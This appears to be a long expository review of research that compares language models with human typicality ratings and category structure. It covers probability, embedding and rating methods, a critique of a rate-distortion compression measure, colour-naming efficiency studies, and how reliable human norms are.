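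Two things other than typicality could raise these probabilities. A model might respond to the words in the first sentence regardless of their order, so the researchers measured the probability after shuffling them. It might also repeat "can dax" because it has just read it, so they measured the probability of the same claim about an unrelated category, such as fruits. These two measures accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores, almost all of it due to repetition. After the researchers removed their influence, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.45. Model size made almost no difference this time, and models that read from left to right did slightly better than comparable ones that read in both directions.

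The induction test comes closer to testing whether a model uses typicality, rather than whether an item and a category appeared together in its training text. But the researchers still compared the models' results with Rosch's ratings. They had no human judgments of the same arguments, so they could not check whether the models' judgments of how convincing the arguments were matched people's.

Misra and colleagues concluded that text alone is not enough to learn typicality as people know it. Their results support this only for the models they tested, which date from 2018 to 2020. The larger ones usually did better on the first test, so later models might do better still.

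### Fifty versions of one model

A single model is like a single participant, whose answers may be unusual. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* repeated the first experiment with groups of 50 variants of each of nine models. The researchers made each variant by switching off about a tenth of the model's artificial neurons at random, and kept the same neurons off while that variant answered all the questions.

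The researchers report the correlation pooled over all items separately from the correlation within categories. They regard the within-category correlation as the proper test, because changing the category also changes the word the model has to predict, and some category names are more common than others. Their pooled results for the original models agreed with those of Misra and colleagues, but the pooled correlations for the groups of variants were lower. Results from single models therefore seem to overstate the effect.

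The strength of the effect varied widely between categories. In BERT it correlated with how often a category's items occurred, on average, in the training text. The correlation was 0.7 across all ten categories and 0.98 without "tool" and "toy". The researchers treated these two as exceptions because people usually think of a hammer as a hammer and not as a tool. But they looked for this reason after seeing the data, and only eight categories remained without the two, so 0.7 is the safer figure.

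Variants of one model all share the same training and are not a sample of people. The researchers do not claim that the variation among them resembles the differences between human raters.

### Methods compared on the same norms

The fairest comparison uses the same human ratings throughout. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* tested many ways of getting typicality out of one BERT model, on Rosch's ratings and on those that Morrow and Duffy collected in Britain. Each figure in the table is a within-category Spearman correlation, averaged across categories. The last row comes from a study of ChatGPT that also used the British ratings.

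| Method | British ratings (younger adults) | Rosch 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Word2Vec, cosine | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BERT, probability of the category name | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| BERT, average embedding, cosine | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| BERT, separate embeddings for each sense | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| WordNet and word frequency | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Last two methods combined | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, rating on request | 0.63 | – |

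The two rows with BERT embeddings show that ambiguity lowers the scores. For the average embedding, the researchers averaged a word's embeddings from many Wikipedia sentences, so "orange" became a mixture of the fruit and the colour. For the next row, they grouped each word's embeddings roughly by sense and compared the closest pair of groups, one from the item and one from the category, which raised the score on both sets of ratings. They chose the layer that scored best for each method, so both scores are somewhat too high.

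BERT's scores on the British ratings range from 0.34 to 0.47, depending only on how the researchers extract typicality from the model. The methods rank differently on Rosch's ratings, where the probability of the category name does slightly better than either kind of embedding. A low score with one method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about typicality.

Combining BERT with WordNet brought the score for Rosch's ratings to 0.53. Her ratings correlate with those of the older British adults at only 0.57, so the combination predicts her students' ratings almost as well as another group of people does. No score should reach 1, because the human averages contain some noise.

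### Asking for a rating

Researchers can give the questionnaire directly to models that follow instructions. In *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, Heyman and Heyman (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to rate how typical each item in a list was of its category. For the British norms they used a scale from 1 to 7, as the original raters had. They also used Dutch-language norms from Belgium, translated into English, with a scale from 1 to 20.

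ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.63 for younger British adults, 0.58 for older British adults and 0.56 for the Belgian students. The table shows how much the results varied between categories.

| Category | Belgian students | Younger British adults |
|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Fruit | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Vegetables | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Tools | 0.29 | 0.52 |
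| Birds | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Four years earlier, the same two researchers had tried to predict the Belgian ratings from static embeddings. The best of their several predictors had an average correlation of 0.37 with the ratings. Without any tuning, ChatGPT beat it in 12 of the 15 categories, but not in birds, tools or vegetables.

The Belgian norms include each student's ratings, so Heyman and Heyman could treat ChatGPT as one more participant. They added its ratings to those of the 28 students who had rated each category, and measured how well each participant agreed with the overall average. ChatGPT agreed less well than every student on birds and better than every student on musical instruments. Across all categories, its agreement was slightly below the average student's. Requiring a correlation of 1 instead would mean requiring a model to match the group's average better than most of its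 members do.

ChatGPT also gave somewhat different ratings when the researchers repeated the questions a few days later. The two sets correlated at 0.86 on the Belgian lists and 0.84 on the British ones, about the same as when people repeat their ratings a day later. The two sets agreed less for some categories, including birds, and ChatGPT's ratings for those categories tended to match people's less well. Averaging several sets of answers would probably have raised the scores.

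Asking ChatGPT for ratings may have worked better than measuring embeddings because ChatGPT was a much larger and newer model than BERT or Word2Vec. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's internal embeddings, and Shani and colleagues excluded GPT-5 and Claude because theirs are also unavailable. To separate the method from the model, researchers would have to take one open model, ask it for ratings, and measure its word probabilities and embeddings on the same items. Until they do, the weak correlations between embeddings and human ratings do not show how the strongest models would rate a penguin.

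### How researchers ask now

Heyman and Heyman gave ChatGPT a whole category at once, in the same conversation as the other categories. This is close to Rosch's procedure, since her students also saw whole lists. But a model's answer depends on the text before it, and Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend asking about each word in a separate conversation. For researchers who use lists, they suggest collecting ratings of the same words in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, they probably depend on the order.

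How the answer is chosen matters too. A model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Researchers can avoid much of this randomness by averaging the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5 rating the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery". The model gave 2 a probability of 0.768, 3 a probability of 0.195 and 1 a probability of 0.037, so its rating is 2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158. Such averages can also rank items that have the same most probable answer.

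Recent studies of this kind mostly concern properties of words other than typicality, although one comparison covers typicality for GPT-4o-mini in five languages. Conde and colleagues asked models how familiar English words are. The models' answers had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, or 0.9 after further training on some of the human data. *Machine individuality* (2026) correlated models' ratings with 14 sets of human norms, asking about every word five times and averaging the answers. The researchers had to reverse the models' ratings of how strong an emotion a word arouses, because the published norms reverse the original questionnaire's scale.

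These results show that asking models for ratings is a workable method, but familiarity differs from typicality. A model can learn how common a word is from how often it appears in the training text. To rate how typical a penguin is of birds, the model has to compare penguins with other birds.

### Whether the models have seen the answers

Rosch's tables have been in print since 1975, many textbooks repeat the top and bottom of her lists, and Shani and colleagues have put the ratings online. A model's training data may include any of these, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model could repeat the human answers without having anything like the human concept. Conde and colleagues consider contamination a main concern for closed models and for open-weight models whose makers do not publish the training data.

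Contamination is a bigger problem for some of the three methods than for others. A model that has memorised a table of norms can use it when asked for a rating on the same scale. It is harder to see how the table would make the static embedding of "penguin" less similar to that of "bird". But a textbook passage on typicality could slightly raise the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a".

When Heyman and Heyman asked ChatGPT for ratings, it once cited the 1975 article by Rosch and Mervis, which discusses typicality in general but does not contain the Belgian or British ratings. ChatGPT's results also don't look like recall, because it did worst on birds, the category that textbooks use most often, and gave different ratings on different days. Partial memories could still have helped it in some categories.

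A better test uses human ratings that were not available when the model was trained. Mangiaterra and colleagues came close to this by noting which of their metaphor ratings had been online before the models' training ended. The models agreed best with people on how comprehensible English metaphors are, and those ratings had not been online. But the list also contained literal and nonsensical sentences, which are easy to tell apart, so the high agreement may be partly due to the choice of items. For typicality, researchers could collect new ratings of Rosch's words, or of words that no published list contains. If a model's makers release all its training data, researchers could also search it for the published tables.

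### Naming an example instead of rating one

Rank correlations show whether a model puts items in the right order, but not how strongly it favours the first one. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured this by asking 105 models for one example of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and for any word at all. Each model answered every question eight times. The models included closed ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which researchers cannot examine through embeddings.

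Parikh compared the answers with production norms from American students, collected around 2004, that record the first item each person named. In 18 of the 20 categories that appeared in both, the most common answer was more dominant among the models than among people. On average it made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. For trees, the models named the oak 95% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Other answers that people often give almost disappeared. Among people, 14% named the orange first as a fruit, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

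In the two exceptions, people's answers were more uniform than the models'. Asked for a country, two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models' answers varied among Japan, France, Canada and others. For occupations, "doctor" was about equally common in both groups.

The students listed as many items as they could and Parikh counted the first, whereas the models gave a single word. Wording also matters. The models said "diamond" 30% of the time when asked for a gemstone and 88% of the time when asked for a precious stone. Parikh used the original wording for the categories where it differed. Counting eight answers from each model but only one from each person could also distort the comparison, so Parikh repeated it with one vote per model in 14 categories. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, and the two groups shared a top answer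 in only five categories.

These are production data, so they do not measure typicality directly. But they show a difference that a correlation would miss, because a model could rank every tree by typicality exactly as people do and still name the oak almost every time.

The difference seems to grow after a model has learned to predict text. Parikh tested published copies of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of its training. Before any training as an assistant, it gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good responses, and later stages changed it little. Part of the increase comes from learning to answer questions at all. The earlier copy already ranked the common answer above the other leading candidates in 68% of the categories, so fine-tuning seems to have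 strengthened an existing preference.

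## Testing how models and people trade compression against detail

Any set of categories gives up some detail in return for being simple. The word "bird", for example, leaves out what sets a penguin apart from a robin. In their third test, Shani and colleagues compared how models and people make this trade. They score a grouping of words with one number, L, and a lower L is better:

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster)

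X is the list of items, C is the grouping, and β sets how much the second term counts.

### The two terms

The first term, which Shani and colleagues call complexity, is the mutual information between items and clusters. It measures how much a person who hears only the cluster learns about which item is meant. For n items, it equals log₂ n minus the average, over all items, of log₂ of the size of the item's cluster.

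Identifying one of eight equally likely items takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. If the items form two clusters of four, knowing the item's cluster leaves four candidates, which take 2 more bits to tell apart. The cluster therefore supplies 1 bit, which is the complexity of the clustering. With clusters of six and two, an average of (6 × 2.585 + 2 × 1) ÷ 8 = 2.19 bits remain, so the complexity is 3 − 2.19 = 0.81 bits.

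The second term, distortion, measures how spread out each cluster is in the model's embeddings. The distances in this table come from invented embeddings of four birds and four fruits, in which the birds are close together and some way from the fruits. In the third row, two of the fruits are in the birds' cluster.

| Grouping of the eight words | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | L when β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
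| One cluster | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Birds and fruits, four each | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Six and two | 0.81 | 1.47 | 2.28 |
| Eight single words | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |

Putting all the words in one big cluster is as simple as possible but loses everything that separates them. Keeping eight words separate preserves every distinction but gives no compression. Keeping all 552 words from Rosch's 1975 study separate would take 9.1 bits.

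Complexity depends only on cluster sizes. Swapping two birds for two fruits would leave it at 1 bit but raise the distortion.

### Where the objective comes from

Shani and colleagues combined two older theories. One is Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which describes compression that loses some information, as when a program shrinks a photo file. It adds the number of bits the compressed version needs to a weighted measure of how much that version differs from the original.

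The other theory is the information bottleneck. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed that the details worth keeping depend on a second signal. If X is a photograph of a face and Y is the person's name, a good short code for X keeps whatever helps identify the name and drops the rest. The method minimises I(X;Z) − β × I(Z;Y), where Z is the code and both terms are in bits.

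A list of words comes with no such Y. Shani and colleagues acknowledge this and use the tightness of the clusters instead. Some measure of similarity is necessary here, because information measures ignore meaning. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows this with four kinds of picture. If the only aim is to keep information about the labels, grouping a border collie with a teapot is as good as grouping it with a golden retriever.

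The second signal, Y, lets the researcher state in advance what counts as a useful detail. Without Y, anything that moves two embeddings apart counts, including differences in grammar or in how common the words are.

Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, adapted the method differently, replacing its first term with the entropy of the code. This change puts each item in exactly one cluster. The test by Shani and colleagues also assigns each word to one cluster, so there the entropy equals the term it replaced. Strouse and Schwab (2017), in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, used the slightly blurred position of each data point as Y. This version clusters points by location, as k-means does, but keeps both terms in bits.

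### What the groupings scored

Shani and colleagues ran k-means on each model's embeddings with various numbers of clusters and calculated L for each result, with β set to 1. They then calculated L for the human categories in the same embeddings. The models' clusters had lower (better) scores at every number of clusters they tried, for both static and contextual embeddings. Static embeddings had the lowest scores.

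They conclude that models "aggressively compress", whereas people keep seemingly inefficient categories because these preserve nuance and help with flexible reasoning. They also report that the human categories have higher "mean cluster entropy", which they take as a sign of greater internal diversity, but they give no formula for this measure.

To test whether a low L makes a model more capable, Shani and colleagues compared L with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Across 13 models trained to follow instructions, the correlation was −0.20 (p = 0.51). (The main text prints the p value as if it were a second correlation.) They infer that efficient compression does not predict ability, but 13 models are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39, so the true correlation could be fairly strong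 and negative, which would mean that better compressors do better on the exam.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which uses a different measure, did find that models closer to optimal compression do better on benchmarks. It treats a model's whole training as compression, in the information-bottleneck sense, of the text it learns from. It also reports a correlation of 0.76 across 47 models between performance and how much information a model's representations hold about people's preferences. Neither result concerns word categories, but together they are a reason not to assume that compression and ability are unrelated.

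### Why the human categories were bound to lose

The comparison takes place entirely within the model's embeddings. K-means is designed to minimise the squared distances from items to cluster centres, and the average of those distances is the distortion, the second term of L. Nobody adjusted the human categories to fit the embeddings, so with the same number of groups, they can have lower distortion only if k-means stops before finding the best grouping.

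The first term, complexity, also favours the models. For a given number of groups, complexity is highest when all the groups are the same size. Rosch's 1973 list has six words in each of eight categories, so its complexity is exactly 3 bits, the maximum for eight groups. On this list, the best grouping into eight that k-means could find would therefore score at least as well as the human categories on both terms, whatever people's concepts are like.

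Rosch also chose similar numbers of words for each of her 1975 categories, so their complexity is within about 0.01 bits of 3.32, the maximum for ten groups. If "mean cluster entropy" also depends on the sizes of the groups, the human figure is higher for the same reason.

A simple control would show how much of the gap the method itself produces. Researchers could score the clusters that k-means finds in BERT's embeddings using Llama's embeddings, then do the reverse. Each model's clusters would probably score worse in the other model's embeddings than that model's own clusters do. The reasoning of Shani and colleagues would then imply both that BERT preserves more nuance than Llama and that Llama preserves more than BERT.

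Scoring both groupings in a space that neither came from would be fairer. Rosch and Mervis had people rate the similarity of pairs of items within a category. Adding ratings of pairs from different categories would give a human similarity map of the whole list, and the human categories might well have the lower L on it.

### Adding bits to distances

At other numbers of clusters, the result depends on how large the distances are compared with the bits, and so on the scale of the embeddings, which varies between models and between layers of one model. Suppose a model had the same eight words in the same arrangement, but with every coordinate halved. Squared distances would fall to a quarter. L would be 0.5 for one cluster and 1.1 for two, birds and fruits, so a single cluster would now be the best grouping, although the relations between the words had not changed.

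Scaling all embeddings to length 1 would make models easier to compare but would not settle the balance between the terms. The average squared distance from the overall centre could then be at most 1, so at β = 1 a single category containing all the words would score at most 1. Ten equal categories would score at least 3.32, so even sensible ones would rank worse than the single category.

The choice of β therefore matters a great deal. In an appendix, Shani and colleagues calculated the ratio of distortion to complexity at other values of β, and found that it varied less for encoders than for decoders. This compares models only with one another, so it does not show whether the human categories would still score worse than the models' at those values.

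They also found that encoders had less distortion than decoders at any given complexity. Since each model's distortion is measured in its own units, some of this difference may come from the scale of the embeddings.

Even a model with poor categories can have a low L. Among the 13 models compared on MMLU, L ranged from 1.32 to 2.47, and the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 (8B) had the second-lowest score, 1.35. Distortion cannot be negative, so this model's complexity was at most 1.35 bits, whereas eight equal groups would have a complexity of 3 bits. Neither the table nor its caption gives the number of clusters, but if there were eight or more, k-means must have put most of the words into one or two very large groups. The static embeddings of the original Llama 3 (8B) also matched the human categories barely better than chance, with an AMI between 0.02 and 0.04. The original version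 of Gemma 2 (9B) matched the categories better, but its instruction-trained version had the highest L of the 13.

The results for other languages support the same conclusion. Shani and colleagues translated the word lists with Google Translate and repeated the test in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. The embeddings were more compressed than in English, especially in small models. They attribute this to the models having seen less text in those languages. If a model can score better by knowing a language less well, the score is a doubtful measure of efficiency.

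### Whether people keep the nuance

The human side of the comparison consists of one label per word. L does not use the typicality ratings, which record a kind of nuance, so the human score would have been the same if Rosch's students had rated every bird equally typical or had agreed about every borderline case. The labels do not record what people represent when they think of birds, so a high L for the labels cannot show that people's representations are rich.

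Shani and colleagues describe "fundamental differences between artificial and natural intelligence" in their abstract, but they are more careful in their appendices. There they write that their measures do not capture every aspect of human abstraction, and call them a proxy and "one lens among many". They also list as limitations that categorization data may be a biased benchmark, that their study uses only text, mainly in English, and that other models or representations might behave differently.

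There seems to be no published critique of L itself. Bolik and colleagues repeated the clustering and typicality tests on the same file, but not the test that uses L.

Evidence that people's responses are more varied than models' has to come from other studies. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) collected associations with objects, concepts and emotions in five social domains. People's answers had higher entropy than those of GPT-4o mini and a Llama 3.2 model in all five domains. This result resembles Parikh's finding that models nearly always name the oak as a tree. But the study compares answers from many people with repeated answers from one model, and a group can give varied answers even if each person's concepts are simple.

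### Colour, where the human data suit the method

Colour names have the second signal that word lists lack. A speaker sees a colour, forms a slightly imprecise impression of it and says a word, and the listener must work out which colour the speaker saw. A good vocabulary is simple but still gives the listener a lot of information about the colour.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, put this into the original formula. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), they represented the speaker's impression of each colour as a bell curve whose width reflects how well people can tell colours apart. Complexity is the information that words carry about the impression, and accuracy is the information they carry about the colour itself. For each β, one can calculate the best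 possible vocabulary, and together these vocabularies form a limit that no language can beat. For example, a vocabulary with a single word for all colours has zero complexity and zero accuracy.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the colour vocabularies of many languages lie close to this limit, and that differences between languages mostly amount to different values of β. Later studies applied the method to other areas, including personal pronouns and markers of tense. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended it to animals and to household containers, which people name inconsistently and with overlapping terms. It also explains how a vocabulary can be efficient even when its categories overlap and speakers sometimes use one word and sometimes another for the same thing. The Princeton students' changing answers about parachutes may be an example,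 although nobody has tested this. L cannot represent such variation because it assigns each word to one cluster.

These results conflict with the idea that human categories are inefficient. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, then tested language models against the same limit. They asked 39 models to name 330 standard colour chips, each given as red, green and blue values, by choosing from 14 English colour words, and compared the answers with those of English speakers. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-trained Gemma 3 (27B) came close to the English system, but many others, including the instruction-trained Llama 3.3 (70B), did not. The models' vocabularies were often simpler than the English one.

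A model might name colours well just by repeating what it has read, so Imel and Zaslavsky ran a second experiment, modelled on a 2013 study with people. They randomly paired colours with nonsense words such as "tovo" and showed a model six examples of each word. The prompt gave the colours as numbers labelled "features" and did not mention colour. The model then labelled all 330 chips, and a sample of its labels became the examples for the next round, for up to 13 rounds. Over such a chain of rounds, a learner's own preferences gradually replace the random starting labels.

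All four large models tested moved towards the efficient limit, covering most of the distance within about four rounds. Gemini's final vocabularies covered roughly the same range of complexity as human languages, while those of Gemma, Qwen and Llama were simpler. Of 20 chains with four smaller models, 19 ended up using the same word for every colour.

This gives some support to half of what Shani and colleagues concluded, since several models did simplify more than people do. But the cause may be poor recall rather than a preference for compression. Learning 14 words meant keeping track of 84 examples, and Imel and Zaslavsky point out that most of the models could not reliably recall them. With 14 words, a simple program that gave each chip the label of the nearest example also matched human languages better than the three weaker models did, but worse than Gemini did.

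All the models named colours poorly when the coordinates came from CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human perception, rather than the red, green and blue values common on the web. Their success with the web values may therefore depend on familiarity with that format. To go beyond colour, Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini pictures of circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke. Its categories became more compact over the rounds, but the researchers did not measure how efficient these categories were or test other models on this task.

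## How stable the human ratings are

Tests of typicality in models treat the average human rating of each item as the right answer. The average ratings from random halves of Rosch's students correlated at 0.97 or better, but individual students may still have disagreed a good deal.

### Precise averages from people who disagree

Suppose that any two raters' scores for a list of items correlate at r on average. We can then think of each person's ratings as having a part that everyone shares, which makes up a proportion r of the variance, and a personal part, which makes up the remaining 1 − r. In an average over k people the shared part stays the same, but the personal parts mostly cancel and their variance shrinks to (1 − r) ÷ k. The shared proportion of the variance in the average is its reliability, R:

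R = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ k) = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. R is also the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of k people. At Princeton, 24 people rated typicality, so with r = 0.45, R is 10.8 ÷ 11.35, or about 0.95.

The formula can also be used to estimate the agreement between individual students from the reliability of the group. Each half of Rosch's sample had about 104 students, and two such halves will correlate at 0.97 if pairs of students correlate at only 0.24. Her pairs probably agreed better than that, but we can't conclude so from her published reliability.

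Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reported both kinds of agreement for the same 31 students. They rated 20 items in each of ten categories, six of them Rosch's. The table compares the predicted correlation between two halves of the group, of 15 people each, with the one Scott observed. The predictions come from the formula.

| Category | Average correlation between two people | Predicted between halves | Observed between halves |
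|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Furniture | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Vegetables | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Sports | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Weapons | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Animals | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Toys | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Superheroes | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Fish | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Monsters | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The prediction is within 0.03 of the observed value for seven categories and too high for the other three. Students barely agreed with one another in their ratings of monsters, yet the average ratings from 15 students still correlated at 0.78 with the average ratings from the rest.

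An average can also hide disagreement among the raters. Uyeda and Mandler printed the standard deviation of the ratings for every item, which Rosch did not. On their list of countries, Africa has an average of 4.84 and a standard deviation of 2.67. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 2.9, so most students must have written a number close to 1 or 7. Roughly a third seem to have taken Africa for a good example of a country, and most of the others for a very bad one, though the average alone would suggest that the students judged it a rather poor example.

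The standard deviations also show that the order at the top of a list can be unreliable. The four birds rated most typical in San Diego were the dove, bluejay, robin and sparrow, with averages from 2.04 to 2.16. Each average comes from 50 students and has a standard error of about 0.2, so another 50 students could easily have ranked the four differently.

### Two people, and one person twice

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied disagreement between individuals in a 1987 chapter, *The instability of graded structure*. He calculated the correlation between every pair of raters within each of 20 groups, and the groups' averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. He also had people rate the same items twice. According to a summary on the blog Academic Logbook (2012), their two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and 0.80 after a week or more. Barsalou concluded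 that people put a concept together for each occasion from part of what they know, rather than retrieving a fixed one from memory.

Scott thinks the numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Barsalou himself reported that people hardly changed their ratings of very typical and very atypical items. Most changes were in the middle of the scale, where people who use the ends for clear cases have several numbers to choose from. People were more consistent, both with themselves and with one another, when they ranked the items instead of rating them, so some of the instability comes from the scale.

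People are less consistent when they have to think of the items themselves. Francis Bellezza (1984) had people name members of categories twice, a week apart. A person's two lists scored 0.69 on a measure of overlap, and lists from two different people scored 0.44. When people listed the properties of things instead, the scores were about 0.50 and 0.20. Production norms, from which Rosch drew her words, rely on this kind of recall, and they are stable only because they pool the answers of hundreds of people.

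If people differed only through carelessness or passing moods, they would agree with their own earlier ratings no better than with a stranger's. Hampton and Passanisi (2016), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, tested this with students in Sicily, who rated 12 items in each of six categories and did so again two weeks later. Their ratings correlated with their own earlier ones at 0.62 on average, and with another student's at 0.37. (The researchers dropped five students whose ratings matched a classmate's so closely that they suspected copying.)

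The two correlations allow a rough division of the variance. The correlation between two people gives the part that everyone shares. Subtracting it from a person's correlation with themselves gives a stable personal part, and the rest changes from one occasion to the next. The table shows this division for Hampton and Passanisi's study and for a 2006 study by Wenchi Yeh and Barsalou, whose figures come from a review by Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), *Typicality*.

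| Ratings | Two people | One person, two weeks apart | Shared | Stable and personal | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and Passanisi | 0.37 | 0.62 | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Yeh and Barsalou, no context | 0.45 | 0.81 | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| Yeh and Barsalou, with a context | 0.70 | 0.88 | 70% | 18% | 12% |

The personal part may be somewhat overestimated, since people can remember the ratings they gave two weeks earlier. Hampton and Passanisi also deliberately chose items of middling typicality to bring out differences between people, which lowers both of their correlations. People would agree more on a list that ran from robin to bat.

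Hampton and Passanisi then tested whether personal differences in typicality ratings came from differences over which features matter, such as whether physical effort is important to sport. The similarity between students' typicality ratings at the first session correlated at 0.28 with their similarity at the second. But similarity in typicality ratings correlated at only 0.07 with similarity in feature ratings, no higher than when the two sets of ratings concerned different categories. People's differences over typicality are real, but nobody has traced them to differences in what they consider essential.

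### Contexts and points of view

In 1983 Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben had people read a sentence before rating how typical different beverages were. After a sentence about secretaries drinking a beverage during their morning break, people ranked coffee first, then tea, then milk. When the sentence was about a truck driver having a beverage with a donut at a truck stop, milk ranked above tea. Barsalou and Daniel Sewell asked American students to rate birds from different points of view. The students judged robins and sparrows typical from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks typical from a Chinese one. Students who took the same point of view agreed closely, though their ratings do not show what people in China think.

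Scott objects that these raters may have answered a different question. Someone who reads about the secretaries may be rating examples of "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", in which case the concept of a beverage has not changed. Dieciuc and Folstein suggest as a compromise that long-term memory holds a fairly stable structure based on shared features, and that people draw on different parts of it for different tasks. They cite patients with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of word meanings. These patients lose knowledge of atypical members of a category before typical ones, whatever the task, which is hard to explain if typicality exists only in the moment of rating.

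Rosch's students could also use the other words on the page as context. Scott removed this context by showing items one at a time on a screen, with the ten categories mixed together. The average ratings for four categories still correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of another group that had rated whole pages. The other words on the page therefore don't affect the averages much, although a sentence that suggests a particular situation can change their order.

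In Yeh and Barsalou's study, people agreed much more when they were given a context. The raters for the classic norms had none, so each person decided alone what the category name called up. Shani and colleagues gave the models no context either, so the models and the human raters were treated alike in this respect. But the human averages they used combine ratings based on whatever situations the students happened to imagine.

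### Groups of people behind one average

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' personal differences are unrelated, which is false if the raters fall into groups with different ideas of the category. Steven Verheyen and Gert Storms (2013) looked for such groups in yes-or-no judgments about eight categories, and in five of them two or more groups fitted the data better than one. According to Hampton and Passanisi, one group accepted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time and hiking only 40%, while the other group did the reverse.

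If the groups were the same size, darts and hiking would both have an average acceptance of about 60%, and the published table would rank them as equals, although hardly anyone in either group saw them that way. A model that had learned either group's idea of sport perfectly would get no credit on these two items, and recruiting more raters of the same kind would not help.

Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count such variants in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person judged all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians against one target, then judged them again in the same sitting. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. For each word, a statistical model then grouped people into clusters, balancing fewer clusters against better prediction of the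 answers. With about 90 people per word, it found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

Marti and colleagues raised these numbers using a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. They conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. They estimate that two random people have a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a variant for an animal. In a second experiment, people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the number of clusters was similar.

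The exact count is open to doubt. The method assumes that people fall into separate types, so if they differ by degrees, it divides a continuum into groups. It also treats every question as equally reliable, though people may well waver more on some, such as whether a salmon or a whale is more like a finch. And because people gave both answers in one sitting, the method would count a passing view of the question as a lasting concept. Marti and colleagues think their number is more likely too low than too high, since 36 questions can reveal only some of the differences.

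Their figure for agreement between people is also puzzling. They report an average of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But when a question has two possible answers and a share p of people choose the first, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. An average of 33% therefore cannot be a plain rate of agreement. If the figures are corrected for chance, 50% would mean that two people gave the same answer to about three questions in four.

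The participants expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. Rosch's students probably assumed the same.

### The noise ceiling

The reliability of the average ratings, R, also limits how closely a model can be expected to correlate with them. Suppose a model gives exactly the ratings we would get from an unlimited number of raters. The observed averages are these true ratings plus an error unrelated to them, so the covariance between the model's ratings and the observed averages equals the variance of the true ratings. Dividing this by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which is the standard deviation of the true ratings divided by that of the observed averages. Since R is the ratio of the two variances, the highest correlation to expect is √R, called the noise ceiling.

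For 24 raters with r = 0.45, the ceiling is √0.95, or about 0.98. Noise in the average rating therefore does little to explain a low score. A model that scores 0.4 would score about 0.41 against a noiseless average, and one that scores 0.7 would score about 0.72.

One person's ratings correlate with the average of 24 others at √0.45 × √0.95, or about 0.65. A model that correlates with the group's average at 0.7 therefore predicts it slightly better than a typical member does, though about half of the variance remains unexplained. A model at 0.4 does clearly worse than a typical member. Heyman and Heyman made this kind of comparison directly, between ChatGPT and individual Belgian students.

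These ceilings are for ordinary correlations. Rankings are noisier, because a small change in an average can move an item several places. The rank correlations between the two halves of Uyeda and Mandler's raters imply that the ceiling for a ranking based on all 50 raters is about 0.94 for birds and 0.89 for beverages, their least reliable category.

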